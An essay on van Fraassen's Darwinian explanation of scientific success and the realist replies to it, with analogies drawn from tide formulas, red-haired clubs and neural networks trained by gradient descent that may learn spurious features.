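# Selectionist explanations of success, from van Fraassen to gradient descent

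## What did van Fraassen say about why science succeeds?

A selectionist explanation accounts for success by the removal of whatever failed. The medieval bridges still standing in European cities are remarkably good at surviving floods, partly because the weaker ones washed away centuries ago. In *The Scientific Image* (1980), the philosopher Bas van Fraassen explained the success of science in this way. Scientists throw out theories that fail, so it is unsurprising that the theories they keep are successful, and we can understand why those theories work without supposing that they are true. The same reasoning seems to fit artificial neural networks, since training shapes a network by reducing its errors. How well it fits depends on what van Fraassen claimed, which is narrower than the slogan people tend to remember.

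### Scientific realism and the no-miracles argument

Van Fraassen was arguing against scientific realism, the view that our best theories are at least approximately true, including their claims about things we cannot observe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism* counts as observable only what the unaided senses can detect, which includes planets and platypuses but not proteins or protons. Realists take physicists' claims about protons literally and think they are roughly right, though even realists concede that many of our best theories are probably false, strictly speaking. They also tend to restrict the view to mature theories that have done more than fit existing observations, usually by correctly predicting something new. Empirical success, in this debate, means getting observable results right, above all results that played no part in building the theory.

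The best-known argument for realism starts from the success of science. In the 1960s the philosopher J. J. C. Smart considered the view that statements about electrons are only instruments for predicting what happens in galvanometers and cloud chambers. He argued that if this were true, we would have to believe in a "cosmic coincidence", because the predictions would keep coming out right for no reason. Hilary Putnam's famous version, from 1975, is that realism is "the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a ...". Philosophers now call this the no-miracles argument. Its defenders reason that we should take scientific theories to be approximately true, because their success would otherwise be a miracle, and we shouldn't accept a miracle when an ordinary explanation is available.

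The realist's argument from the success of science is an inference to the best explanation. Van Fraassen illustrated this kind of reasoning with a mouse in the wall: somebody hears scratching, finds the cheese gone, and concludes that a mouse has moved in. Musgrave, in *The ‘Miracle Argument’ For Scientific Realism*, defends the realist's use of the inference but notes that a mouse is observable, so believing in the mouse amounts to believing that everything observable will be as if there were a mouse. Electrons are unobservable, so a person can believe that everything observable will be as if there were electrons without believing in electrons. The dispute is about which of these two beliefs success supports. An argument of this form also depends on the rival explanations being worse, and van Fraassen answered it by proposing a rival.

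### Constructive empiricism

Van Fraassen's position, which he called constructive empiricism, is that science aims at empirically adequate theories. A theory is empirically adequate if everything it implies about observable things and events is true; in an older phrase, it "saves the phenomena". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism* stresses that this covers all actual observable phenomena, including those that nobody has observed or ever will. An empirically adequate theory of the planets has to be right even about nights when no astronomer was looking. To accept a theory, in van Fraassen's view, is to believe that it is empirically adequate and to commit to working within it, and no further belief is required. He admitted that acceptance already carries a risk of being wrong, but he thought that believing the theory to be true was riskier and that nothing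 in science required it.

Whether something is observable depends on what humans can perceive with their unaided senses. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism and Antirealism* gives the standard examples of Jupiter's moons, which are observable because a person could travel close enough to see them without instruments, and electrons, which are unobservable because no one could see one from anywhere. The constructive empiricist reads claims about electrons as literally as the realist does, but can remain agnostic about whether they are true.

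Van Fraassen also defined empirical adequacy more exactly. He treated a theory as a family of mathematical structures, called its models. The theorist specifies certain parts of those models, the empirical substructures, as candidates for directly representing observable phenomena. The theory is empirically adequate if it has some model whose empirical substructures are isomorphic to everything that measurement reports can describe, meaning that the two match element for element and relation for relation. John Norton's draft chapter *Constructive Empiricism* (2023) gives a simple example. A theory of mass allows any positive real number as a value, but a balance only ever gives a ratio of whole numbers, such as 314/100 of a unit. These ratios are the empirical substructure. Someone who accepts the theory believes that every reading will match one of the real numbers, but need not believe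 that any object has a mass of exactly π units.

Van Fraassen took his example of a theory that is empirically adequate but false from Newton, who believed in an absolute space that nobody can observe. If we add to Newton's laws of motion and gravitation the postulate that the solar system's centre of mass moves through absolute space at a constant velocity *v*, we get a different theory for each value of *v*. These theories all have the same observable consequences, because under Newton's laws a steady motion shared by everything in the system does not affect how the parts move relative to one another. In a world where Newton's laws got every observable motion right, the theories with *v* = 0 and *v* = 10 kilometres per second would both be empirically adequate, but at least one would be false, since the solar system cannot be both at rest and moving. The example needs an imaginary world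 because Newton's theory is in fact neither true nor empirically adequate, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks.

Van Fraassen invented a philosopher, Leibniz*, who accepts Newton's theory as empirically adequate without believing it. Van Dyck, in *Constructive Empiricism and the Argument from Underdetermination*, argues that critics have misread the purpose of this character, which is to show that such an attitude is possible. Van Fraassen nowhere claimed in the book that it would be irrational to also believe the theory. The Darwinian passage calls for the same restraint in reading. If it succeeds, it removes one reason for thinking our theories true but leaves open whether they are.

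### The mouse and the cat

Van Fraassen's discussion is on pages 39 and 40 of *The Scientific Image*. He began by calling science "a biological phenomenon", an activity of one kind of organism that helps it deal with its surroundings. This made him think the success of science needs a different kind of explanation from the realist's, and he contrasted two accounts of why a mouse runs from a cat.

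The older account of why a mouse runs from a cat, which van Fraassen took from Augustine, is that the mouse perceives that the cat is its enemy. The mouse runs because its mind correctly reflects the enmity between cats and mice. Van Fraassen chose the example because it has the same form as the realist's explanation of science, in which theories succeed because they reflect the structure of things.

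The Darwinist answers, "Do not ask why the mouse runs from its enemy." Species that could not cope with their enemies have died out, so the only species left are ones that can. This explanation does not refer to what the mouse thinks, so it works equally well whether the mouse has a concept of an enemy or a reflex triggered by a certain shape or smell.

Van Fraassen then applied the same answer to science. He argued that every theory enters a life of fierce competition, "a jungle red in tooth and claw", and only the successful ones survive. The success of current theories is therefore no miracle, and to a Darwinian mind it is "not even surprising". The biological analogy is loose, because a cat is a predator, whereas theories mostly compete with one another. The cat's counterpart would have to be something like a failed prediction. Van Fraassen also left out inheritance and variation, so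 the passage uses only the elimination part of Darwin's theory.

Commentators differ over what kind of reply this is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in its entry on realism, classes it as a doubt about whether the success of science needs explaining. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it as a competing explanation, similar to the observation that clever people build theories, throw out the bad ones and refine the rest. The second reading is probably better, because van Fraassen introduced the mouse example by saying that a different kind of explanation "is required", although his phrase "Do not ask" favours the first.

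### What the last clause concedes

At the end of the passage, van Fraassen wrote that the theories that survive are the ones that "in fact latched on to actual regularities in nature". His explanation of success therefore depends on what the world is like as well as on how scientists select theories. If nature had no regularities, scientists could keep discarding theories forever and never be left with one that predicted anything. A theory that merely happened to be right so far, with no regularity behind its results, would not fit his description of a survivor.

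The regularities in question are observable ones, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on constructive empiricism. On this reading, theories compete to describe the observable world accurately, and a false theory can win. An earlier passage in the book, on pages 23 to 25, supports this reading. As *The Coincidentalist Reply to the No-Miracles Argument* points out, van Fraassen had already argued there that a theory succeeds because certain observable regularities hold, and that one may treat those regularities as brute facts. He added that realists have to stop explaining somewhere too. He and the realist therefore agree that a successful theory fits something outside itself, but they disagree about whether its success gives us reason to think it also fits what we can't observe.

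A real case from astronomy comes close. Musgrave quotes Smart's observation that Ptolemy's system, with the earth at rest and the planets moving on epicycles, gives almost the same predictions about the planets' apparent motions as the Copernican system. It even gets the periodic backward motion of Mars right. Ptolemy's tables described a real regularity in the sky, though his system was wrong about what caused it.

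The mouse raises a slightly different problem, which concerns tracking. A concept *tracks* a property when it responds to that property itself and would still do so if the property's usual accompaniments changed. Suppose the mouse flees whenever it meets a certain smell. As long as all and only cats have the smell, the mouse copes with cats as well as any mouse could. But its response does not track cats, because it would ignore an odourless cat and flee from a cushion sprayed with the smell. Ptolemy's astronomer was right about what could be seen but wrong about what lay behind it, whereas this mouse responds to one observable thing in place of another. Both can survive selection as long as conditions stay the same.

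### A short passage and a long debate

Van Fraassen did little with the argument. He immediately turned from criticising realism to building constructive empiricism, which makes no further use of Darwin, and he seems to have returned to the passage only in a brief comment in 1985, replying to the realist Richard Boyd. Norton quotes the passage in a footnote as a "celebrated riposte" but finds the book's main answer to the no-miracles argument in van Fraassen's theory of explanation. There van Fraassen argued that an explanation answers a question somebody has in a particular context, so a theory can explain well without being true.

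Van Dyck says, admitting some exaggeration, that trying to refute the book became a standard exercise for realist philosophers, and Norton gave up hope of surveying the literature on it. The two pages on the mouse drew many responses of their own. The realists Philip Kitcher, Jarrett Leplin, Peter Lipton, Musgrave and Stathis Psillos all criticized them, mostly on the ground that weeding out failures does not explain why any particular surviving theory works. P. Kyle Stanford and André Kukla, who are not realists, also found the argument inadequate. K. Brad Wray has defended it, and the name "selectionism" comes from his work.

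### How training shapes a neural network

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. It takes numbers as input, such as the brightness of each point in a photograph, and combines them in successive layers according to the weights. It then outputs numbers, such as the probability that the photograph shows a cat. The weights are random at first, so the output is useless.

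Training changes a network's weights using examples whose right answers are already known. The loss measures the network's error on those examples. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the right answer. A network that gave it 0.9 has a loss of about 0.1, one that gave it 0.5 has a loss of 0.7, and one that gave it 0.01 has a loss of 4.6, so confident mistakes raise the loss the most. Gradient descent trains the network through repeated small changes to the weights, each in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Engineers usually adjust a single network many thousands of times, whereas scientists choose among rival theories, and it is an open question how much of the Darwinian explanation still applies to gradient descent.

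A low loss on the training examples proves little by itself, because a large enough network can memorise them. Engineers therefore test the finished network on examples they kept out of training, called held-out data. Good results on held-out data are empirical success in the sense that matters to realists, since the model was built without them. But held-out examples normally come from the same source as the training examples. Inputs produced in the same way as the training data are *in-distribution*, and inputs produced differently, say by another camera or in another country, are *out-of-distribution*. A network can do very well on in-distribution inputs and badly on out-of-distribution ones.

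A network computes many intermediate values between input and output. A *learned concept* is one of these values, or a combination of them, that has come to respond to a recognisable category and to affect the output. It forms during training, without anyone designing it, because it helps to lower the loss. Researchers usually name it after whatever it seems to respond to.

### The same question about learned concepts

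Suppose engineers train a network to tell cats from dogs, using a photo collection in which every cat is indoors and every dog is outdoors. One network might form a concept that responds to cats, while another might form one that responds to carpets and sofas. Both would have a low loss and do equally well on held-out photographs from the same collection. Only out-of-distribution pictures, with cats in gardens and dogs on sofas, would reveal the difference, because the second network would get all of them wrong.

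Someone who sees only that a network recognizes cats in photographs can explain its success in two ways. The realist explanation, like Augustine's, is that the network has a concept that tracks cats. An explanation like van Fraassen's is that training removed whatever produced errors, so what remains produces few of them. This requires no assumption about cats. Van Fraassen also said that surviving theories have latched on to actual regularities in nature. Similarly, the trained network must have latched on to some regularity in the photographs, but this could be the furniture that appears with the cats.

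The parallel is imperfect because van Fraassen was agnostic only about unobservable things, such as electrons, and cats are observable. His reasons for agnosticism therefore give no reason to doubt that a network has a concept of cats. That doubt comes from the example of the smelling mouse, which shows that success on the data may not distinguish a property from the things that usually accompany it. Some networks are closer to the physicist's position. Van Fraassen treated observability as relative to the community doing the observing. If that idea can be stretched to machines, a network trained only on text can observe only text, so cats are as unobservable to it as electrons are to us.

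The harder question is whether the removal of error explains a concept's success even if the concept does not track the property that people credit it with and name it after. Because carpets are real too, it would be too easy to ask only whether the concept tracks something real.

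## Does weeding out failures explain why a particular survivor works?

Most critics of the mouse passage accept that scientists discard theories that fail and that this explains something, but they object that it doesn't explain what the realist asked about. People who wonder at the success of science may be asking why scientists hold such successful theories, or why a particular theory, such as the kinetic theory of heat, works. Van Fraassen could be right about the theories as a group without explaining why the kinetic theory works.

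### A hundred tide formulas

Suppose a harbour master collects 100 formulas for predicting tide heights and checks each against a month of measurements. She keeps the five that stay within ten centimetres of the measurements all month and throws the other 95 away. A visitor asks why every formula in the office is accurate. She can answer that she got rid of the inaccurate ones, and she could give this answer without knowing anything about tides.

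Then the visitor asks why one of the five, formula 37, is accurate. The test can hardly be the reason, since formula 37 gave the same heights before and after the test and would be just as accurate if she had kept all 100. The reason presumably lies in how the formula relates to the sea. Perhaps it adds together the pulls of the moon and the sun, which do raise the tides. Formula 52 might just repeat the heights from an earlier month with a similar moon, and formula 80 might be nonsense that happened to fit for 30 days. They are all in the office because they passed the test, but they may have passed it for different reasons.

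Park, in *On the Evolutionary Defense of Scientific Antirealism* (2014), argues that van Fraassen's explanation would get the order backwards if it were meant to cover single theories. The kinetic theory of heat made true predictions first and survived afterwards, so its success explains its survival. Leplin, Stanford and Wray all read van Fraassen as explaining only why we have successful theories. *The Coincidentalist Reply to the No-Miracles Argument* points out that the order of van Fraassen's book supports this reading, because his account of single theories comes some fifteen pages before the mouse passage.

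Park doesn't think this excuses the selectionist. Neither Ptolemy nor Copernicus set out to explain the phases of Venus, but when Galileo observed them, they still favored Copernicus's theory over Ptolemy's. Park thinks realism likewise gains an advantage if it can explain why a particular theory works and selectionism can't, whatever selectionists intended to explain.

### The red-haired club and the Wimbledon finalists

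Lipton made the point with a club that admits only people with red hair. The admission rule explains why everyone in the club has red hair, but it doesn't explain why any particular member has it, since she had it before she joined. Leplin's version is about tennis. The Wimbledon finalists are great players, and we can explain this by the severity of the rounds they had to get through. But if we ask why these two people are so good at tennis, the rounds are no help, because being good is what got them through. (A critic could say the same to anyone who cites a neural network's training history to explain why the network works.)

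Tennis players improve by playing hard matches, so a tournament career, unlike club membership, does more than filter them. Scientists also revise theories between tests. This complicates the objection, but van Fraassen mentioned only survival and elimination.

Musgrave and Kitcher doubted that the Darwinian explanation was an explanation at all. In 1988 Musgrave objected that nobody explains a mouse's biological success by saying that an unsuccessful mouse would have died. Kitcher thought the Darwinian explanation came close to the old caricature of Darwinism, that survivors survive because they are the kind that survives. Real Darwinists, he said, ask which relationships between organisms and their surroundings lead to reproductive success. A biologist who studies the mouse wants to know how running away helps and harms mice. Kitcher wanted philosophers to ask, similarly, which features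 of successful theories make them predict and explain so well.

Whether the charge of tautology holds depends on what "success" means. If a successful theory is just one that has survived, then "the successful theories survive" is empty. But in the debate about realism, success means accurate prediction, and it is a discovery about scientists that they keep theories for that reason, since they might have kept the ones their teachers liked. The harbour master's explanation also has content, because she could have chosen formulas by the seniority of the people who sent them in. But this reply doesn't meet Kitcher's demand, because someone can know exactly how the harbour master chose and still not know what makes formula 37 accurate.

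### Real genotypes

Psillos restated Lipton's club example in biological terms. An organism's phenotype is its observable traits, and its genotype is its genetic make-up. Psillos said that the club's rule works on the phenotype, and that van Fraassen's explanation does too, with empirical success as a theory's phenotype. To explain why one person has red hair, we would look to her genes. Psillos thought that successful theories also share something like a genotype, approximate truth, which explains their success at a deeper level than selection does. He added that the two explanations are compatible, so a realist can accept everything van Fraassen said about selection.

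In fact, only about 80% of red-haired people have the genotype associated with red hair, and some people with that genotype have hair of another colour. Genes produce traits in interaction with an environment, so even a complete list of someone's genes would not be enough to tell what they look like. If truth were related to success as this genotype is to red hair, some successful theories would not be even approximately true and some true theories would be unsuccessful, both of which antirealists have claimed for decades.

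The genotype is also unlikely to be the deeper explanation. The red-hair genotype usually brings fair skin, which makes vitamin D efficiently in weak sunlight but carries a higher risk of skin cancer in strong sunlight. Fair skin helped the genotype spread in places with little ultraviolet light, and red hair spread with it. An explanation of why there are red-haired people therefore has to mention sunlight, which was part of the environment that selected the genotype. The rule of Lipton's club has no such role, because it does not affect how many red-haired people there are.

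Convergent evolution makes a shared genotype look even less likely. Eyes have evolved independently several times because light is useful almost everywhere, but the genes behind them differ. Similarly, scientists may end up with some successful theory wherever nature has regularities to predict, but the biology gives no reason to think that all such theories must share one underlying feature.

These facts seriously weaken Psillos's comparison, but they do less to undermine the question behind it. A red-haired person who lacks the usual genotype still has red hair because of her own genes and development, not because of the club. But Psillos can no longer assume that the reason is the same for everyone. Formula 37 may work because it is right about the moon, and formula 52 because one month resembles another, so the harbour master would have to examine each formula separately to learn why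 it works.

### Does natural selection explain why this animal has its traits?

Van Fraassen's critics assume that selection cannot explain an individual's features. Philosophers of biology have argued about this since 1984, when Elliott Sober claimed that natural selection can explain why a trait is common in a population but not why any particular animal has it. He thought only inheritance and development could explain that. Pust's *Natural Selection Explanation and Origin Essentialism* (2001) named Sober's position the Negative View and the opposite position, which Karen Neander and Mohan Matthen defended, the Positive View.

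Witteveen (2019), in *Natural Selection and Contrastive Explanation*, defends Sober with an example very like Lipton's. Rose always has blue-eyed partners because she strongly prefers blue eyes to brown. Her preference doesn't explain why Thom, her current partner, has blue eyes, because he had them before she met him and would have had them even if she had preferred brown.

Neander replied that natural selection affects which animals exist in the next generation as well as which survive in this one, because the survivors have offspring. She put most weight on cumulative selection, which builds up a complicated trait over many generations. Selection spreads the early steps towards an eye through a population, which makes it more likely that some later animal will have the next one. This does not happen in Rose's case, because her choice of partners does not produce more blue-eyed men.

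Sober's defenders answer that we have to be careful about which fact needs explaining. According to Helgeson's *What Selection Can and Cannot Explain* (2013), Sober was asking why an individual has its traits "rather than the very same individual having different traits". If selection had gone another way, different parents would have had different offspring, and this animal would not have existed. This answer relies on origin essentialism, the view that an individual could not have had parents other than the ones it actually had. Matthen rejected the view as an everyday intuition that has no place in biology. Witteveen replies that critics who reject it must also show that a change in selection could have caused this same animal to have different parents, and none of them has.

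Bence Nanay tried to avoid the problem with an example. An animal inherits trait A from its mother. Food is short, and the mother lives long enough to breed only because her brother, who has trait B, dies. Nanay concluded that the uncle's death helps to explain why the animal has A. Witteveen objects that if the uncle had lived and the mother had starved, she would have had no offspring, rather than offspring with B instead of A. The uncle's death may help to explain why the animal exists, but that is different from explaining why it has A.

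Sober's side has the stronger argument, though perhaps not in every case. Tim Lewens imagined a trait that develops normally only if enough of an animal's neighbours have it too. If selection keeps the trait common among the neighbours, it seems to help explain why this animal has it. Witteveen counts this as a developmental explanation in which selection plays a part, which saves the Negative View but looks a little like relabelling. Cheng, in *Organismic Traits and the Explanatory Scope of Natural Selection*, thinks the two sides mostly explain different things, since the Positive View concerns the whole fact that an animal has a trait and the Negative View only one contrast within it. Cheng also thinks the Negative View is false as a universal claim, and offers symbiosis, selection at the level of genes and horizontal gene transfer as exceptions. In horizontal gene transfer, a living bacterium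 can pick up a gene from another, so whatever made the gene common may well help explain why this particular bacterium has it.

The Negative View looks even more plausible for scientific theories than for animals. An animal could have had a different coat and still been the same animal, but a theory with different content would be a different theory. If physicists had applied other standards in 1916, they might have rejected general relativity, but they could not have changed its content. Neander's argument also depends on reproduction, which van Fraassen left out.

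Suppose the harbour master now asks for twenty new variants of each of her five survivors, tests all 100, and repeats this for several rounds. A formula from the last round might contain a correction for the shape of the bay, partly because earlier formulas with a rough version of that correction did better than formulas without one. Her testing then helps explain what is in the formula. But to explain why a formula with that correction predicts the tides, she still has to refer to the bay. So if Neander's argument carries over to theories, the history of selection helps explain what a theory contains. The theory's success also depends on how those contents fit the world.

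### Answers that do without truth

An antirealist can accept all this and look for some property other than truth that explains why a particular theory succeeds. Van Fraassen proposed empirical adequacy. Musgrave thinks this explanation is circular. He takes the fact to be explained to be that all of a theory's predictions about observable things are true, which is just what empirical adequacy means.

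The objection is less damaging if the fact to be explained is more modest. A theory can be successful because some of its claims about observable things have turned out true, whereas an empirically adequate theory is right about all of them. Explaining a dozen correct predictions by saying that the theory is right about everything observable is a bit like explaining why this stone fell by saying that stones fall. The explanation goes beyond the fact it explains, but many people would not find it satisfying. Some realists say that such a complete fit would itself be a miracle.

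Stanford proposed in 2000 that a false theory succeeds because its predictions are close to those of the true theory, whatever that is. We could then explain Ptolemy's success without mentioning any of Copernicus's specific claims. Musgrave objects that the explanation lies in those specific claims. In the Copernican system, the outer planets sometimes seem to move backwards because the earth overtakes them in its yearly orbit of the sun. Ptolemy's earth stands still, but he gave each outer planet an epicycle that takes exactly one year, which reproduces the effect of the earth's motion. If we are told only that Ptolemy's predictions match those of some true theory, we learn little more than that they are accurate.

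Musgrave's realist explanation of Ptolemy's success is that what the theory implied about how the earth, the sun and the outer planets move relative to one another was true. This is a better answer than "the theory is approximately true", because it identifies the part responsible for the success. It is also weaker than the realism van Fraassen was attacking, because a theory can succeed when that one part is true and nearly everything else is wrong, as Ptolemy's did.

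### Two miracles and a psychic

In 2002, Eric Barnes distinguished two versions of the no-miracles argument. In the *miraculous theory argument*, the supposed miracle is that a particular theory succeeds. In the *miraculous choice argument*, it is that scientists managed to choose successful theories. Van Fraassen's reply addresses the argument about choice, but realists object that it leaves the argument about particular theories unanswered.

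*The Coincidentalist Reply* accepts the complaint but denies that it matters. In its main example, a customer of a company called Psychics-R-Us types in a random three-digit number, 137. A woman named Clara, who has had no hint of the number, replies that it is 137. This is impressive until the customer learns that 100,000 people sent in guesses and that a computer discarded the wrong ones and picked one of the rest at random. The company concedes that it was bound to find somebody with the right number, but insists that the customer has not explained how Clara in particular got it right. The customer still wants a refund, and surely deserves one. Clara's success may have no explanation beyond luck, but that gives nobody a reason to think she is psychic.

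Suppose that exactly one of the 100,000 candidates is psychic. Before the test, the chance that Clara is the one is 1 in 100,000. A psychic would be certain to get the number right, and anyone else has a 1 in 1,000 chance, so her right answer multiplies the odds that she is psychic by 1,000, to about 1 in 100. The customer could have worked this out before hearing Clara's name, because the computer picks at random from the one psychic and the roughly 100 ordinary people who guess correctly, and learning that it picked Clara doesn't change the odds.

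The general argument has the same form. Let *S* be the fact that scientists selected a particular theory *t*, and let *T* be the claim that whichever theory they selected is true, or near enough to true for the realist's purposes. Given *S*, *t* is true if and only if *T* is, so the two claims have the same probability. But if we know nothing special about *t* in advance, assuming that the selected theory is true does not make *t* more likely to be the one selected. So P(*S* | *T*) ≤ P(*S*), and by Bayes' theorem P(*T* | *S*) ≤ P(*T*). If we had no good reason beforehand to think that the selected theory would be true, finding out which theory it was does not give us one.

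The answer then depends on who was in the pool. If 10,000 of the 100,000 candidates had been psychic, about 90 of the others would have guessed right by luck, and the chance that the computer had picked a psychic would be over 99%, even though the filter is the same. The paper acknowledges this and defends only the conditional claim that if selection explains, without appeal to truth, why scientists choose successful theories, then nobody has to explain the success of each theory separately. That condition holds only if successful but false theories are plentiful and scientists' methods do not strongly favour the true ones.

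Realists can object that scientists have often had very few theories to choose from, sometimes only one. The paper replies that scientists have few options because they favour simple and fruitful theories, and that many more would fit the observations if we ignored those preferences. The two sides disagree partly about whether simplicity is a sign of truth. Unlike Clara, theories also get things right repeatedly, but the paper notes that the customer could have revealed the number one digit at a time. About 10,000 lucky guessers would then survive the first round, 1,000 the second and 100 the third, and each of the last hundred would have been right every time.

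The argument shows that a coincidence can be acceptable when we know that the pool was large and made up mostly of guessers. We know this about Psychics-R-Us because the company told us. Nobody has a comparable count of the theories that scientists might have considered, and people who propose theories are not guessing at random. Richard Boyd argued that scientists choose well because they look for theories that fit with the ones they already accept, which are roughly true. An antirealist can answer that the accepted theories need only be right about observable things. Boyd's account also does not easily explain the first good theory in any field, which had no successful predecessor to fit with.

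### Rivals or complements?

Wray thinks that the selectionist and realist explanations are rivals. In *Resisting Scientific Realism* (2018) he concluded that "the inference from success to truth is unwarranted", because we can explain why our theories succeed whether or not they are true. He also counts a theory as successful if it does better than its competitors, so there will always be successful theories, just as there are always two finalists at Wimbledon. But this is a rather low standard. The best of 100 hopeless tide formulas would meet it, and that isn't the kind of success that people have called a miracle.

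Wray also argues that selectionism explains more than realism does. It accounts for the failure of theories that once did well, such as Ptolemy's, which ran into trouble over the phases of Venus and the moons of Jupiter. A realist cannot say that Ptolemy's theory used to be true and then stopped. Park answers that the realist can say Copernicus was closer to the truth. He imagines 100 people in Los Angeles who each take a step towards the White House. None of them arrives, but all of them are closer than they were. Similarly, the later theories in a long line of false ones may still be nearer the truth. This is a fair point, but the example assumes that everyone is walking in the right direction, and Wray doubts that successive theories are moving towards the truth.

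Kok Yong Lee argued in 2021 that the two explanations don't compete, because they answer different questions. Biologists explain the elephant's trunk both by its genes and by the history in which longer-nosed elephants did better, without having to choose between them. Lee holds that truth is the mechanism behind a theory's success and selection is the history of that success, and that a complete understanding needs both. The harbour master's case supports Lee, since her test explains why formula 37 is in the office and the moon explains why it works.

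Park's later paper, *The Realist and Selectionist Explanations for the Success of Science* (2022), agrees that the two explanations are compatible but objects to calling them complementary. One explanation of lightning is that Zeus is angry, and another is that warm and cold air have collided. We don't say that these explain different aspects of lightning, because we don't believe the one about Zeus. Calling realism and selectionism complementary therefore assumes that realism is true, which Wray denies. Park is right, but a weaker version of Lee's claim escapes the objection. It is fair to ask what makes a particular theory work, and the history of selection doesn't answer that. This leaves room for another answer without assuming that the answer is the theory's truth.

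Park also argues that selectionists undermine themselves by relying on evolutionary theory, one of the theories they are supposed to be cautious about. A reviewer of his paper replied that Leplin's remark about Wimbledon needs no biology, because we can know by ordinary observation that a tournament has hard qualifying rounds or that scientists drop theories that fail. Park calls this the reviewer's most forceful objection, and it seems hard to answer.

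Compatible explanations can still compete for our belief. A leaking pipe and an overturned bucket could both have wet the kitchen floor, but once we find the bucket we have less reason to suspect the pipe. The best case for Wray is that selection can likewise weaken the argument for the truth of our theories without ruling it out, so long as false theories could easily have passed the same tests. Stanford was not persuaded that it does even this. In *Resisting Scientific Realism with or Without van Fraassen's Darwinian Explanation* (2020), his review of Wray's book, he held that selection answers a different demand from the one realists make and gives antirealism no independent support. Selection gives little help to antirealists who have no other reason to expect many successful false theories, and those who have one don't need it.

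Shech (2022), in *Darwinian-Selectionist Explanation, Radical Theory Change, and the Observable-Unobservable Dichotomy*, also rejects Wray's explanation and says that an antirealist like Wray needs to take a stance on inductive inference, meaning on when past observations justify conclusions about unobserved cases. The harbour master also needs to take a stance on this if she plans to use formula 37 next month.

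## Why should a survivor go on succeeding?

The harbour master tested her formulas against last month's tides, but ships need tide heights for next month. She threw away the formulas that failed, which explains why the five she kept got last month right, but not why they should get next month right. Lipton objected in 1991 that van Fraassen's explanation has the same limit. Discarding failed theories explains why the theories we still have did well in the tests so far, but not why they should do well in the next one. Psillos took up the objection and thought that realists could answer it. If a theory is approximately true, it was right in the past for a reason that still holds, so we should expect it to be right again.

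Selection makes continued success harder to explain in one respect. A test keeps every tide formula that fits the data, whether it fits because it captures the moon's effect or by luck, and a lucky formula can't be expected to keep fitting. Anyone who explains success by elimination therefore needs some idea of how many survivors were lucky. Wray answered Lipton by comparing theories with species. Statisticians have a different answer, which applies equally to neural networks and tide formulas.

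### Wray's answers

In *But Can the Anti-Realist Explain the Success of Science?*, a chapter of *Resisting Scientific Realism*, Wray (2018) defends van Fraassen's explanation, building on his own papers from 2007 and 2010. He argues, among other things, that realists exaggerate what needs explaining. In his view, a theory succeeds by beating its rivals, and the standards scientists apply may be loose. Medieval astronomers were generally content to place a planet in the right sign of the zodiac, to within fifteen degrees, about thirty times the width of the full moon. It would not be surprising if a theory that met this standard in one century met it again in the next.

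Loose standards can't fully explain why surviving theories keep succeeding, because physicists now correctly predict the strength of the electron's magnetism to better than one part in a billion. If success only means doing better than rival theories, we can be sure that some theory will be ahead next year, but not that it will be the same one or that it will be reliable enough to navigate a ship.

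Wray's second answer takes the comparison with natural selection literally. We expect a species that has survived until now to survive a bit longer, unless its environment changes or new competitors arrive. He thinks we should expect the same of theories, so a theory's continued success needs no special explanation while conditions stay the same.

Realists care most about cases where conditions changed and a theory got something right that nobody had built it to predict. Wray's third answer is that false theories have done this too. The usual example in the debate is Augustin Fresnel's theory of 1818, in which light consisted of waves in an ether that filled all space. There is no such ether, yet the theory correctly predicted a bright spot in the middle of the shadow of a small round disc. Siméon Poisson derived this prediction and thought it absurd, but François Arago did the experiment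 and found the spot.

This third answer damages the realist's explanation without supplying another. Realists may be able to explain such cases, perhaps by arguing that everything Fresnel's prediction depended on was true, in which case Wray has no counterexample. If they can't, realism already has a problem, whether or not theories resemble species. Either way, we would still want to know why Fresnel's theory was right about the shadow.

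### How long do species last?

About 99% of the species that have ever lived are extinct, so Wray's expectation is reasonable over a century and badly wrong over ten million years. Intuition is a poor guide here because hardly anyone has watched a species die out. By one estimate, natural selection could turn a mouse into an animal the size of a cat in 20,000 years. That is far too slow for a biologist to see in the field, but too fast to show up in fossils that geologists can date only to the nearest 100,000 years or so. Over periods long enough for natural selection to change a species, one that stays the same becomes more surprising the longer it lasts.

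Wray's exceptions also remove most of the content from his claim. Species disappear by dying out, often because their surroundings change, or by evolving into something else. Any new species is by definition a new competitor. Setting aside changed environments and new competitors therefore excludes nearly everything that ends a species, so it is unsurprising that species survive otherwise.

Wray could fairly reply that the shipowners want to know about next month, not the next ten million years, and that species do persist over a month. But then the argument no longer depends on natural selection. Mountains and bus timetables also tend to last another month, and we expect this because they have lasted so far.

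Wray's position has a further difficulty. He relies on the pessimistic induction, the argument that our successful theories are probably false because the successful theories of the past turned out to be false. Park points out that those past theories also turned out to be wrong about observable things. If the induction is sound, we should expect current theories to start making bad predictions at some point. We can also expect them to go on succeeding only if those failures are some way off, and we can't estimate how far from the comparison with species.

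### Would science be like art?

Van der Merwe (2023), in *Grounding the Selectionist Explanation for the Success of Science*, thinks that Wray has changed van Fraassen's explanation without admitting it. In van Fraassen's version, the surviving theories match observable regularities, while Wray puts more weight on scientists' interests and the standards they agree among themselves. He writes that scientists "can change the standards to ensure that at least some theory passes through".

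If theories survived in this way, van der Merwe argues, science would be as faddish as art. Marcel Duchamp exhibited a shovel and a bottle rack, and John Cage composed four minutes and thirty-three seconds of silence. Both are in the textbooks partly because they ignored the standards of their day, and nothing outside the art world prevented artists and critics from changing those standards. Scientists, by contrast, have chosen theories in much the same way for about 300 years. Van der Merwe attributes this to a *testability norm* they all accept, which requires a scientific theory to make claims about the physical world that observation could show to be false. Unlike a preference for simplicity, a concern for observation is something a physicist cannot give up and still be doing science.

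A reviewer of the paper objected that Wray needs to claim only that social factors are necessary for setting scientific standards, which allows evidence to be necessary too. Van der Merwe answers with quotations like the one about changing the standards, and these seem to make a stronger claim. But Wray also writes that scientists tend to discard theories that fail to account for what they have observed, so he is probably closer to van Fraassen than the comparison with art suggests.

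Boats offer some support for van der Merwe's distinction. The French philosopher Émile Chartier remarked in 1908 that islanders copy the boats that come back, so one could say the sea designs them. A century later, Deborah Rogers and Paul Ehrlich compared Polynesian canoes and found that features affecting how a canoe sails had changed more slowly than its decoration. Carvings on the bow can change with fashion because, unlike the shape of the hull, they don't affect whether the canoe sinks.

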